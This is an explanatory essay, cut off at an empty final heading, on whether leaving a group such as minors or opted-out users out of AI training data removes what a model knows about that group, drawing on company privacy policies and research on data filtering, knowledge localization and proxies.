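# Does Excluding a Group's Data Remove What an AI Model Knows About the Group?

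## What excluding a population means and what can remain afterwards

Population exclusion means leaving a defined group's data out of the dataset used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers do this before or while building the dataset, so the model is never trained on that data. Unlearning, by contrast, changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or facts. Developers mostly exclude minors and users who have asked a company not to train on their conversations, usually for reasons of privacy and consent. The finished model may still have knowledge about an excluded group, because people outside the group produce a great deal of material about it.

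### How training works and where a group can drop out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict text. They process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a probability to every token that might come next. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) divide training into stages in *SoK*, a survey of what such models retain from their training data. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well in documents, mostly public web pages and books. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on prompts paired with suitable responses. People then rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model again. Users' chats can enter at these later stages, since their requests can serve as prompts and they can supply ratings.

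A rule about chats therefore does not affect the pretraining documents. OpenAI states in its *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, that it also develops its models from information publicly available on the internet. That information includes much of what people have written about teenagers.

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so developers filter it with classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a small model itself, that scores each document for some property, such as the likelihood that a child wrote it. The developer then discards every document that scores above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off lets fewer of the targeted documents through but discards more harmless ones.

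Filters are one of four common ways to leave a group out. Companies also set age limits on accounts. OpenAI's minimum is 13, and users under 18 need a parent's permission. Many chatbots let users opt out of training, and website owners can block crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training sets. These last three methods select by source (an account, a user's choice, a website). Only a filter can select by what the material depicts or describes, as when a developer removes pictures of children from an image dataset. So most exclusion in practice keeps out what a group wrote but not what others wrote on the same subject.

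### What developers do with minors' and opted-out users' chats

The most detailed comparison of company practice is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. It concludes that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default (Anthropic since September 2025) and that four appear to train on children's chats.

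The word "appear" is needed because Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not say whether they train on teenagers' chats. Google did disclose that it trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 who opted in. King and colleagues inferred that the other three probably train on teenagers' chats by default, because they admit users from 13 and mention no separate treatment. The inference looks doubtful for Amazon, since the study's summary table lists the company as not allowing accounts at that age. The two exceptions were Anthropic, which accepts no users under 18 but did not verify age at sign-up, and Microsoft, which promised not to train its Copilot chatbot on data from authenticated users under 18.

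OpenAI has since clarified its own policy in *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, which lists a setting named "Improve the model for everyone" that controls whether a teenager's conversations can help improve the company's models. The setting is on by default. A parent who has linked accounts with the teenager can switch it off, and the teenager cannot switch it back on while the accounts remain linked. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* describes the same setting as controlling the training of future ChatGPT models. OpenAI could identify which accounts to leave out, at least roughly, without much difficulty. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company now moves users into a teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

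That default is now at issue in a proposed class action filed in California on 13 October 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight more suits, which state attorneys general announced the next day over a range of other alleged violations.

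Microsoft still promises, in its guide to Copilot for young people, that it does not train AI models on the chats of under-18s. In late 2024 Google saved the Gemini chatbot's activity by default for adults only, and under-18s could choose to turn saving on, which fits the opt-in that the Stanford group described. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as of October 2026, a setting called "Keep activity" controls whether Google trains its models on chats. Turning it off stops training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback, in which case Google can use up to 24 hours of the surrounding conversation. Whatever the setting, Google also turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

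Adults nearly always have to take action themselves to have their data excluded. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, found that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, and James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect chats for improvement. King and colleagues point out that few people change a default without a clear prompt. Opt-out forms can also be hard to find. In *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights nonprofit, summarises its study, which found that Google, Meta and OpenAI do not clearly link their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies. Those forms cover the sale and sharing of personal data, which only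 partly overlaps with training. The default is reversed for business customers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026) says that the company does not train on their data unless they opt in.

OpenAI also applies an opt-out only to new conversations, so a user who opts out after two years may already have two years of chats in the training data. Deleting those chats may come too late, because OpenAI's privacy policy exempts content from deletion if the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the account.

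### Data from a group, data about it, and correlated data

If a developer leaves a 15-year-old's chats out of training, it still trains on what her parents, her teachers and researchers write about teenagers.

Data from a group is whatever its members produced. If the group is children, a girl's chats count, and so do her comments on a public forum, which a crawler may collect. A text message she wrote also counts when her mother pastes it into a chatbot to ask what she meant. A rule based on the account holder's age will miss that message because it arrives through an adult's account.

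Data about a group is material in which other people describe it. For minors, examples include the mother's question, a teacher's account of a difficult class, a paediatrics textbook and a survey of how late teenagers go to bed. Because no minor wrote any of this, a developer who wanted to remove it would have to filter by subject, and would lose much of what a model needs to help parents and teachers.

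Correlated data predicts facts about the group without describing it. The chats of 18-year-olds are probably the clearest case, because someone who turned 18 last month has much the same slang, music and exam worries as someone who will turn 18 next month. School timetables give some indication of when teenagers are awake. Correlated data is the hardest of the three to remove because nobody has a list of which data predicts which facts.

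A leak is different because the exclusion itself has failed. If the girl signs up with a false date of birth, her chats enter the training set. What the model then knows about teenagers is not evidence that the remaining data would have taught it the same.

### Four kinds of knowledge that might survive

Saying that a model knows about teenagers means that it can produce or use correct information about them. This involves several abilities, and excluding teenagers' data may not affect them all equally. Hartmann and colleagues sort what language models retain into six types: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, properties of the training distribution, and the goals that developers instil. They call all six memorization, though the term more commonly means only a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples. Four kinds of knowledge matter most for an excluded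 population.

The narrowest kind of information is an exact record, such as a sentence the girl typed or her phone number. Hartmann and colleagues note that a model is unlikely to infer or correctly guess a long passage or a personal identifier. If the training data contains no copy of the record, the model should not have it.

Facts about named individuals are less likely to be confined to one source. A local newspaper may report that the girl won a swimming race. A model may also infer a fact that no document states. In an example from Hartmann and colleagues, one text says that a person is a student of a certain professor, and another gives the professor's university. A capable model can combine the two to answer where the student studies. The same kind of inference would work for a schoolgirl and her swimming coach.

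Regularities about the group are statements such as "teenagers tend to go to bed late". They aren't about any particular person, and thousands of adults have written them down. A model can still apply them to one person through attribute inference, which means working out an undisclosed trait from other things known about that person. A model with no record of the girl might guess from her spelling and choice of topics that she is about 15.

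The remaining kind is the ability to generate text or images of the group, such as a diary entry in a teenager's voice or a picture of a teenager at a bus stop. A model can have this ability without holding any real teenager's diary or photograph. A developer who is worried about the ability itself is aiming for capability removal, which means making the model unable to do something. Deleting the data that seems to teach the ability is one way to attempt this, but it may fail.

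### The retrained comparison

Suppose a developer leaves minors' chats out of a chatbot's training data, and the chatbot answers questions about teenagers well. No one can tell from the answers alone where that knowledge came from, or whether the chats would have added to it. Comparing the chatbot with a rival company's product does not help either, because the two differ in size, training data and many other respects.

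Comparing a model with a retrained one removes that difficulty. The tester trains two models that differ only in whether the training data included the group's data, then measures how they differ. Hartmann and colleagues describe this test for a single record. Suppose an attacker uses a model to fill in a missing detail of someone's record and succeeds. The model may have memorized the record, or it may have learned the general pattern well enough to predict the detail. To find out which, the tester trains a second model on the same data minus that record and repeats the attack. If the attack now fails, that is evidence that the first model had memorized the detail.

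Excluding one teenager's record leaves the pattern in the other teenagers' records. But if every teenager's data is excluded, any pattern that survives must come from other data about teenagers or from correlated data.

In a hypothetical test of whether a writer is under 18, guessing scores 50% and the model trained with teenagers' chats scores 80%. If the model trained without them scores 78%, then 28 of the 30 points above chance have survived the exclusion. If it scores 55%, only 5 have. The tester needs several training runs of each kind, because even models trained on identical data differ slightly by chance. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Hartmann and colleagues stress, such tests detect only what known methods can extract, so they tend to underestimate what a model has learned.

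Few people run the comparison at full scale because it means paying for pretraining at least twice, and the second model has no commercial use. Outsiders cannot run it because they don't have the chats and often don't have a list of the other training data. The tester also has to know who belongs to the group, which is difficult when users misstate their ages. King and colleagues call it practically impossible to isolate the effect of any particular piece of training data. These obstacles leave researchers with smaller models, or with indirect tests that need more interpretation.

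There are three views on what exclusion achieves. The first is that thorough exclusion removes the knowledge, because a model cannot learn something if its training data has no information about it. The second is that the knowledge is still in the remaining data, because parents, teachers, researchers and 18-year-olds supply most of what the model would have learned from the excluded chats. The third is that exclusion protects the contributors by keeping their own words and records out of the model, but does not stop the model from learning about the population they belong to.

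## The case that thorough exclusion removes the knowledge

Before training, a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random, so the network contains no information about teenagers or anyone else. Whatever it later gets right about the world comes from its training data or from what a user types into the prompt. If neither contains a fact or enough information to infer it, the model can only guess. People who hold the first view conclude that when a model has knowledge about an excluded group, the developer left something in, and a more thorough exclusion would have removed the knowledge.

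### Models trained only on old text

Models trained only on old text are a good test of whether exclusion removes knowledge, because anything they know about later events almost certainly comes from a mistake in the data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and several similar models with other cut-off dates about 1,744 historical events. No model recalled, with the correct year, more than 0.1% of the events after its own cut-off. The highest figure was 0.9% under a looser standard that ignored the year.

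Those figures would mean little if the models recalled hardly anything, and TypewriterLM recalled only about 6% of the events *before* its cut-off with the correct year. Talkie's results are more informative. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the conversational version of Talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its cut-off with the correct year and none of the later ones.

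The few leaks also fit this view. TypewriterLM knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that began before 1913. The archive had dated some of the journals' later volumes by the year the series started. An early version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his first term. The current version knows some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering.

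But a date is an unusually convenient boundary because nobody in 1913 could describe 1918. Removing the later documents also removes all outsiders' accounts of the excluded period. Adults, however, often write about teenagers, so those descriptions would remain after teenagers' own writing was removed. A closer test is to remove a subject that appears throughout everyone's writing.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

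Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce a model that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology. Medical knowledge was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared the usual approach, document filtering, which discards whole pages, with token filtering, which targets only the medical words and phrases within a page.

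The procedure starts with labelled examples. To make them, the researchers ran a sample of documents through an existing language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another AI model wrote a description of each feature, and 600 of the features were reliably medical. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of them, so all of "insert the catheter" would count, not only "catheter".

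Labelling an entire training corpus like this would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used the labelled sample to train a much smaller classifier that they could afford to run on the whole corpus. The classifier reads text in both directions because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" means an illness or a computer program.

Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, there are two ways to keep the model from learning them. Suppose the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". With loss masking, the model processes the whole sentence but is trained to predict only the unmarked words, such as "before lunch". It can still learn something from the medical words because they remain as context. Removal prevents this by also replacing each marked token with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text.

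Rathi and Radford trained separate models, ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same educational web pages. They then measured how well each model predicted medical text. For the largest model, token removal caused a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine, meaning that a model trained on the unfiltered pages could match its performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering caused only about a 30-fold slowdown.

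Each improvement in prediction takes far more computing than the one before, so a moderate difference in prediction corresponds to an enormous difference in computing. The factor of 7,000 therefore doesn't mean that the model knew 7,000 times less medicine.

Exam results are easier to interpret. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions. One answer from a token-filtered model began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and an AI judge rated these models' answers as correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

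In these experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, so larger models did not make up for the missing text by inferring more from the rest. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend up to 5 billion parameters when they removed specialist material such as nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. They suspect that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can pick up from text on any subject, while larger models also learn the specialist subjects themselves, which requires text about those subjects.

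This result supports the first view, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model learned a subject from the few examples that get through the filter. Commercial chatbots are far larger than any model in these tests.

### A larger model and a blunter filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final phase and restored about half of them. The filtered models trained on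 as many tokens in total as the unfiltered one, so a shortage of text cannot explain the differences between them.

The filtered models lost most of the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their ordinary multiple-choice scores also fell, but not all the way to chance. Some of the remaining score may reflect test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Tests of what a model knows about teenagers will need a similar precaution, because a model could get many of those questions right through common sense.

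Excluding the data does not seem to have harmed general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and a wide range of school and university subjects outside biology.

The exclusion stopped working once the missing information appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. A chatbot that can search the web could add many of the missing facts to its own prompt.

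Talkie is a more extreme case. Its training text stops before the first digital computers, yet it can write very simple Python programs after reading a few examples. In one case it wrote the decoding function for a simple cipher by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus. The new information came from the prompt, so this result is consistent with the first view, but it limits what exclusion can achieve in practice. If a mother describes her daughter to a chatbot, the model can reason about the girl however little it learned about teenagers in training.

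*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) points out that filtering also resists later retraining better than unlearning does. However, enough further training on the missing material brings the knowledge back.

### Why labels matter so much

Thorough exclusion depends on finding the right text. Engineers judge a filter by its precision (the share of flagged text that belongs to the target) and its recall (the share of the target text that the filter flags).

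*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. It missed almost none of the text it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A developer could tolerate this for a narrow scientific subject. For a subject as common as teenagers, a filter with the same precision would remove a great deal of ordinary writing about families, schools and sport.

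Token filtering discards less useful text than document filtering, since it can remove a sentence about food poisoning from a page about cheese-making and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford tried filtering different shares of the training tokens, from 3% to 50%. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

Text that the filter misses causes the opposite problem, because a model can learn from small amounts of it. The standard example is GPT-2, the language model introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Its training documents were in English, but they occasionally contained a few words of French, such as a quoted saying. Rathi and Radford recount that this was enough for GPT-2 to use some basic French when a prompt called for it. A filter that removes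 French documents would probably have kept those pages, since nearly every word on them was English.

GPT-2 shows that a rough filter is not enough, but it also supports the principle that thorough exclusion removes the knowledge, because the model learned its French from French text left in the data. A filter meant to exclude teenagers' data could similarly miss messages from teenagers that parents paste into their own chats.

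To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some decisions of their best classifier, which already disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. Filtering became much less effective, and the first few additional errors did the most harm. They also found a partial remedy: a developer can lower the classifier's cut-off until it catches nearly all the medical text, accept the loss of a lot of other text, and train a larger model, which can learn the other subjects from what is left. However, the models got worse at everything as the filter became more aggressive, so removing knowledge of one subject this way would also remove some knowledge of the others.

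### Knowledge localization

Another response to bad labels, called knowledge localization, is to train the model on the unwanted material but confine what it learns from that material to one part of the network, which the developer then deletes. The version that Shilov and colleagues tested builds on a method from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose that the unwanted subject is biology. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for it. In one of the experiments by Shilov and colleagues, this was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the components that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 units that do much of the remaining processing. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently:

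- Text that the classifier confidently labels as biology adjusts only the reserved part.
- For text that is confidently about something else, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Uncertain text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method helps when the classifier fails to label some biology text. Once the reserved part of the network has begun to specialise in biology, it contributes most to the network's output on biology text, labelled or not, so training on that text mostly adjusts the reserved part. An article on frogs that the classifier missed will therefore mainly change the part of the network that the developer is going to delete.

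Shilov and colleagues measured this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million tokens. Leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

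They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this time with errors from a real classifier. For any given level of general knowledge, localization removed more biology than filtering did, even when a strict filter also discarded the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localization needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Roland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they labelled only half of their training data. Their filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, while models trained with their version of localization did only as well as an ordinary model after 60%.

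These models are small, and nobody knows whether the leakage would stay so low in a commercial one. A more basic objection is that localization trains on the data that exclusion is supposed to leave out. It might suit a developer who wants a model that cannot imitate children, but it does not help a teenager who asked a company not to train on her chats, because the company would first have to collect, label and train on them.

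### From medicine to people

None of these experiments removed a group of people from the training data. Medical text is relatively easy to filter because it has its own vocabulary, and a word like "catheter" is a strong clue wherever it appears. But teenagers share most of their language and traits with everyone else. A 17-year-old's question about quadratic equations may be word for word the same as a 19-year-old's, so a classifier that sees only the text can't tell which of them wrote it.

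Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were not reliably harder to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues guess that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, such as scientific facts, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular.

If they are right, exclusion should remove an exact record, such as a girl's phone number, much more easily than a general pattern, such as teenagers' late bedtimes. The ability to write in a teenager's voice is probably more like a general pattern than an exact record, and a model could learn much of it from novels, film scripts and young adults' chats.

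The effect of scale may not carry over either. Filtering did more damage to larger models, and Roland and colleagues favour the explanation that larger models learn more of what is specific to a subject. Nuclear physics has a lot of specific knowledge, but it is much less clear how much is specific to 17-year-olds compared with 18-year-olds. Roland and colleagues caution that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them.

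If two bodies of text contain the same material, a model can apparently learn it from either one. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a model of the same design that they trained on the modern web. Talkie did worse overall, but about half of its deficit disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

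The closest parallel to excluding a population comes from biology. Protein language models predict the building blocks of proteins much as chatbots predict words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models with and without viral proteins. The exclusion badly hurt performance on some families of viral proteins and hardly affected others. Among models trained without viral proteins, larger ones still performed better on them. On one test, these models improved roughly a third as much as unfiltered models did from the same increase in size, although this estimate is uncertain. They could have learned this only from non-viral proteins. People of different ages probably have more in common than viral and non-viral proteins do, so one would expect a model to learn at least as much about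 one age group from data on others, but this is only an analogy.

Exclusion may also leave a model able to recognise a group it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their filtered models and found that it could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well as one built on an unfiltered model. However, the classifier struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seem to have detected that medical text was unfamiliar without learning its content. Similarly, a model trained without teenagers' chats might detect that a message is unlike most of its training data, and a developer with some labelled examples could use that to guess age. This would work only if teenagers' writing stands out, which would also make it easier to filter.

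### The defenders' best reply

Defenders of the first view can answer that a shared vocabulary is only a labelling problem. A token filter classifies words by their context, so it could cut the sentence "teenagers tend to go to bed late" from an article about sleep and keep the rest. They can also point out that people in 1930 shared most of their language and habits with people in 1940, yet Talkie has very little knowledge of the 1940s.

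The best argument for this view is that a model can be right about a group without having knowledge of that group. Suppose a model has never seen anything by or about 15-year-olds and treats them as slightly younger 18-year-olds. It will often be right because the two groups are alike, but it is extrapolating from 18-year-olds and will go wrong wherever 15-year-olds differ from the trend. On this account, thorough exclusion removes knowledge of whatever is distinctive about the group and leaves knowledge about people in general, which nobody was trying to remove.

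I think this is partly right. It implies that slang that only 14-year-olds use, and that no adult has written about, should disappear from the model, which could be checked by comparing the model with one retrained without the group's data. But anyone who makes this argument concedes a lot, because the chatbot may still be able to guess a user's age. A privacy regulator who worries about that will not be reassured to hear that the guess rests on knowledge about people in general.

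The reply also makes the view hard to refute, because any surviving knowledge can be taken as proof that the exclusion was not thorough. The claim is useful only if its defenders say how much a developer would have to remove. For medicine, Rathi and Radford can answer that with a classifier and exam scores. For teenagers, the developer would have to remove the data about them and the correlated data, and the amount of text depends on how closely the group resembles everyone else.

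No company in the Stanford study described anything like this, so even someone who accepts the first view should expect a chatbot trained under the companies' rules to know most of what adults have written about teenagers.

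## The case that the remaining data still carries the knowledge

People who hold the second view think that even a perfect filter for teenagers' own writing would achieve little, because the model would still learn about teenagers from everyone else's data. That data can include patterns the group shares with other people, outsiders' descriptions of the group, and proxies, meaning information that correlates with membership in it.

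### Shared regularities

A 17-year-old's English follows much the same grammar as a 40-year-old's. A model that learns this grammar from adults' writing can apply it to teenagers' writing, even if its training data included no messages from teenagers.

The cleanest tests come from grammar, because researchers can delete every sentence with a certain construction, retrain the model, and compare the results. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing". The test is whether the retrained model still prefers "are" to "is" in such sentences. It could do so by learning from the remaining sentences that verbs agree with the main noun of the subject, and by learning from sentences where "the keys to the cabinet" is the object that its main noun is "keys".

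Models often learn a grammatical construction even when direct examples of it are removed from their training data. According to the literature review in *Under the Influence* (2026), Misra and Mahowald (2024) deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models still generalised to them because related phrases remained. Other researchers filtered a range of constructions out of an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus and also concluded that models learn from indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a search for the sentences that provide this evidence. For each of 15 constructions, the researchers removed the direct examples, ranked the remaining sentences by their estimated influence on the model, and studied the top 60,000.

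There are reasons for doubt, though. *Under the Influence* describes another experiment, in which researchers inserted made-up words into the training text. The models learned to use the words from direct examples but not from indirect ones, so some of the apparent generalisation in the other studies may come from examples that the filters missed. Models also seem to learn meaning less easily than form. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on a human-scale amount of text learned something of the grammar of "let alone" but showed no sensitivity to its meaning. Grammar is also a favourable case for the second view, because hardly anything in a language is more widely shared.

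Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, came closer to excluding a population. They used seven datasets common in discrimination research, on subjects such as income, employment, credit and medical images. In each one they removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test data. They then measured the gap in accuracy between groups. In the employment data, for example, they compared how often the model was right about employed white people and about all other employed people.

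A model predicting employment had a 5-percentage-point gap between racial groups in its accuracy on employed people, whether it was trained on everyone or only on white people. Accuracy stayed the same within each group rather than falling equally in both. Presumably the link between people's circumstances and having a job was similar enough across groups that the model could learn it from one group's records and apply it to the other. Across eight such comparisons, removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two. Removing women from the training data raised the gap between the sexes from 1 point to 6 in detecting disease from chest X-rays, and from 8 points to 21 in predicting income from census data.

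These models made predictions about members of the missing group, which is a narrower ability than knowing about the group. A model trained on men's X-rays may recognise pneumonia in a woman without having learned anything about how women's chests differ from men's. To learn that, it needs a source that mentions the difference.

### Descriptions by outsiders

Outsiders' descriptions can be a much more efficient source than the group's own data. To learn from teenagers' chats that they go to bed late, a model would need a great many messages and some indication of when their writers went to sleep, whereas one sentence in a paediatrics textbook can contain that fact.

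Adults also tend to write about how teenagers are different, because that is what parents and teachers want to know. This is a problem for the first view's best reply, because what outsiders have written about a group will still contain many of the facts that are distinctive about it.

However, what outsiders write about a group may be wrong, and a model without the group's own data has less to correct it with. In another experiment, Ceccon and colleagues left women in the census data but relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners. The gap between the sexes rose to 21 points, the same as when they had removed women. Chatbots don't learn from income labels, but they probably face a similar problem, and a model that learns about teenagers only from adults could end up with adults' misconceptions. A fair test of surviving knowledge should therefore check the model's answers against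 facts about teenagers, because answers that match what adults believe would be much weaker evidence.

### Proxies

The idea of a proxy comes from older research on discrimination by algorithms. Deleting the gender column from a lending model's data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, often fails to stop the model from discriminating by gender because other columns still predict it. As *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains, an algorithm could recover an applicant's gender from their name. Similarly, US law forbids lenders from using race as an input to consumer lending models, but *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) describes a popular method that predicts it from a person's surname and location. When analysts have no data on race, they use such predictions to check whether a model is fair.

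Deleting the most obvious proxies removes only some of the information about group membership. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, tried to predict gender from the same census data. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With only gender and marital status deleted, the best classifier reached 0.94.

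They then deleted age, race, and every column that had a correlation above 0.35 with any of the sensitive ones. That left education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, and capital gains and losses. The best AUC for predicting gender was still 0.80, so the classifier kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. None of the remaining columns was closely tied to gender, but together they still contained a good deal of information about it. The classifier was right about 75% of the time, while always answering "male" would have been right about 68% of the time.

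Proxies vary a lot in strength. In the datasets that Ceccon and colleagues used, the AUC for predicting the sensitive trait ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in the employment data to 0.998 for gender in the chest X-rays.

Deleting a column, as these studies did, leaves the people in the data, whereas excluding a population such as teenagers removes them. The gender classifier learned that certain jobs and hours point to women because it trained on records that gave each person's gender. A model that has never seen a message from a teenager has no such examples. Outsiders' descriptions could fill this gap. If adults have written that teenagers use a certain word, a model can treat the word as a sign of a teenage writer. The second view is strongest when the carriers work together like this, and inference about individuals depends on this combination.

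### How much deletion can remove

*Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) offers a way to quantify the argument. Its method edits the dataset and leaves retraining to the developer, so despite its name it is closer to population exclusion than to unlearning.

They treat each body of data as a probability distribution. Call the unwanted group's distribution p₁, the distribution of the data to keep p₂, and the distribution of the edited dataset p. To compare them they use KL divergence, which measures how badly one distribution describes data drawn from another:

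KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An edited dataset achieves distributional unlearning if it meets two conditions:

- Removal: KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α, so the edited data describes the unwanted group badly.
- Preservation: KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε, so the edited data still describes everyone else well.

The developer chooses α and ε. A higher α requires more forgetting, and a lower ε allows less damage to the rest of the data.

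Suppose the developer deletes the whole group and nothing else. The edited data is then simply p₂. Nobody else's data has suffered, so ε is zero, and the amount of removal is KL(p₁‖p₂). That number depends only on how different the two groups were to begin with. To get more removal, the developer has to distort the data on everyone else. Allouah and colleagues worked out the smallest possible damage when all the distributions are Gaussian (bell curves) with the same spread:

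ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁‖p₂)

Suppose a developer scores every message on a single scale, such as formality. The scores in each group form a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the average is 0 for teenagers and 1 for adults. For two such curves, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the averages, so deleting every teenager's message gives 1²/2 = 0.5 nats of removal.

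If the developer wants 2 nats, the average of the edited data has to be 2, because 2²/2 = 2. The developer can only reach that average by altering the adults' messages, for instance by deleting informal ones until the average rises from 1 to 2. The edited data is then as far from real adults as adults were from teenagers, so the damage is 0.5 nats. The formula also gives (√2 − √0.5)² = 0.5.

If the groups are instead 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, whose averages differ by only 0.1, deleting all the 17-year-olds' messages yields 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats. Reaching 0.5 nats, which did no damage in the first example, would now do about 0.4 nats of damage to the data on 18-year-olds.

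At 0.5 nats, a model fitted to the edited data gives the group's scores, on a geometric average, about 61% of the probability that a model fitted to the group itself would give them. At 0.005 nats the figure is 99.5%, so a model fitted to data with no 17-year-olds still describes their scores almost perfectly.

Deleting a group's data removes only what set the group apart. This also explains why filtering out medicine worked so well, since medical text is very unlike other text. A low number may mean that there was little special knowledge about the group to lose, so it doesn't show that the model kept a lot of it.

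Allouah and colleagues also prove a result about prediction, which applies to a model that predicts an illness from a list of symptoms. Training the model on the edited data raises its error on the unwanted group by at least α minus a second quantity, which measures how much the group's symptoms alone differ from those in the edited data. If teenagers have different symptoms from adults, but any given set of symptoms means the same illness at every age, the second quantity cancels out α and the result no longer guarantees any increase in error. An ideal model would then diagnose teenagers just as well without their records. Something close to this probably happened in the employment data, where leaving out everyone who wasn't white made no difference to the gap.

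### Deleting part of a group

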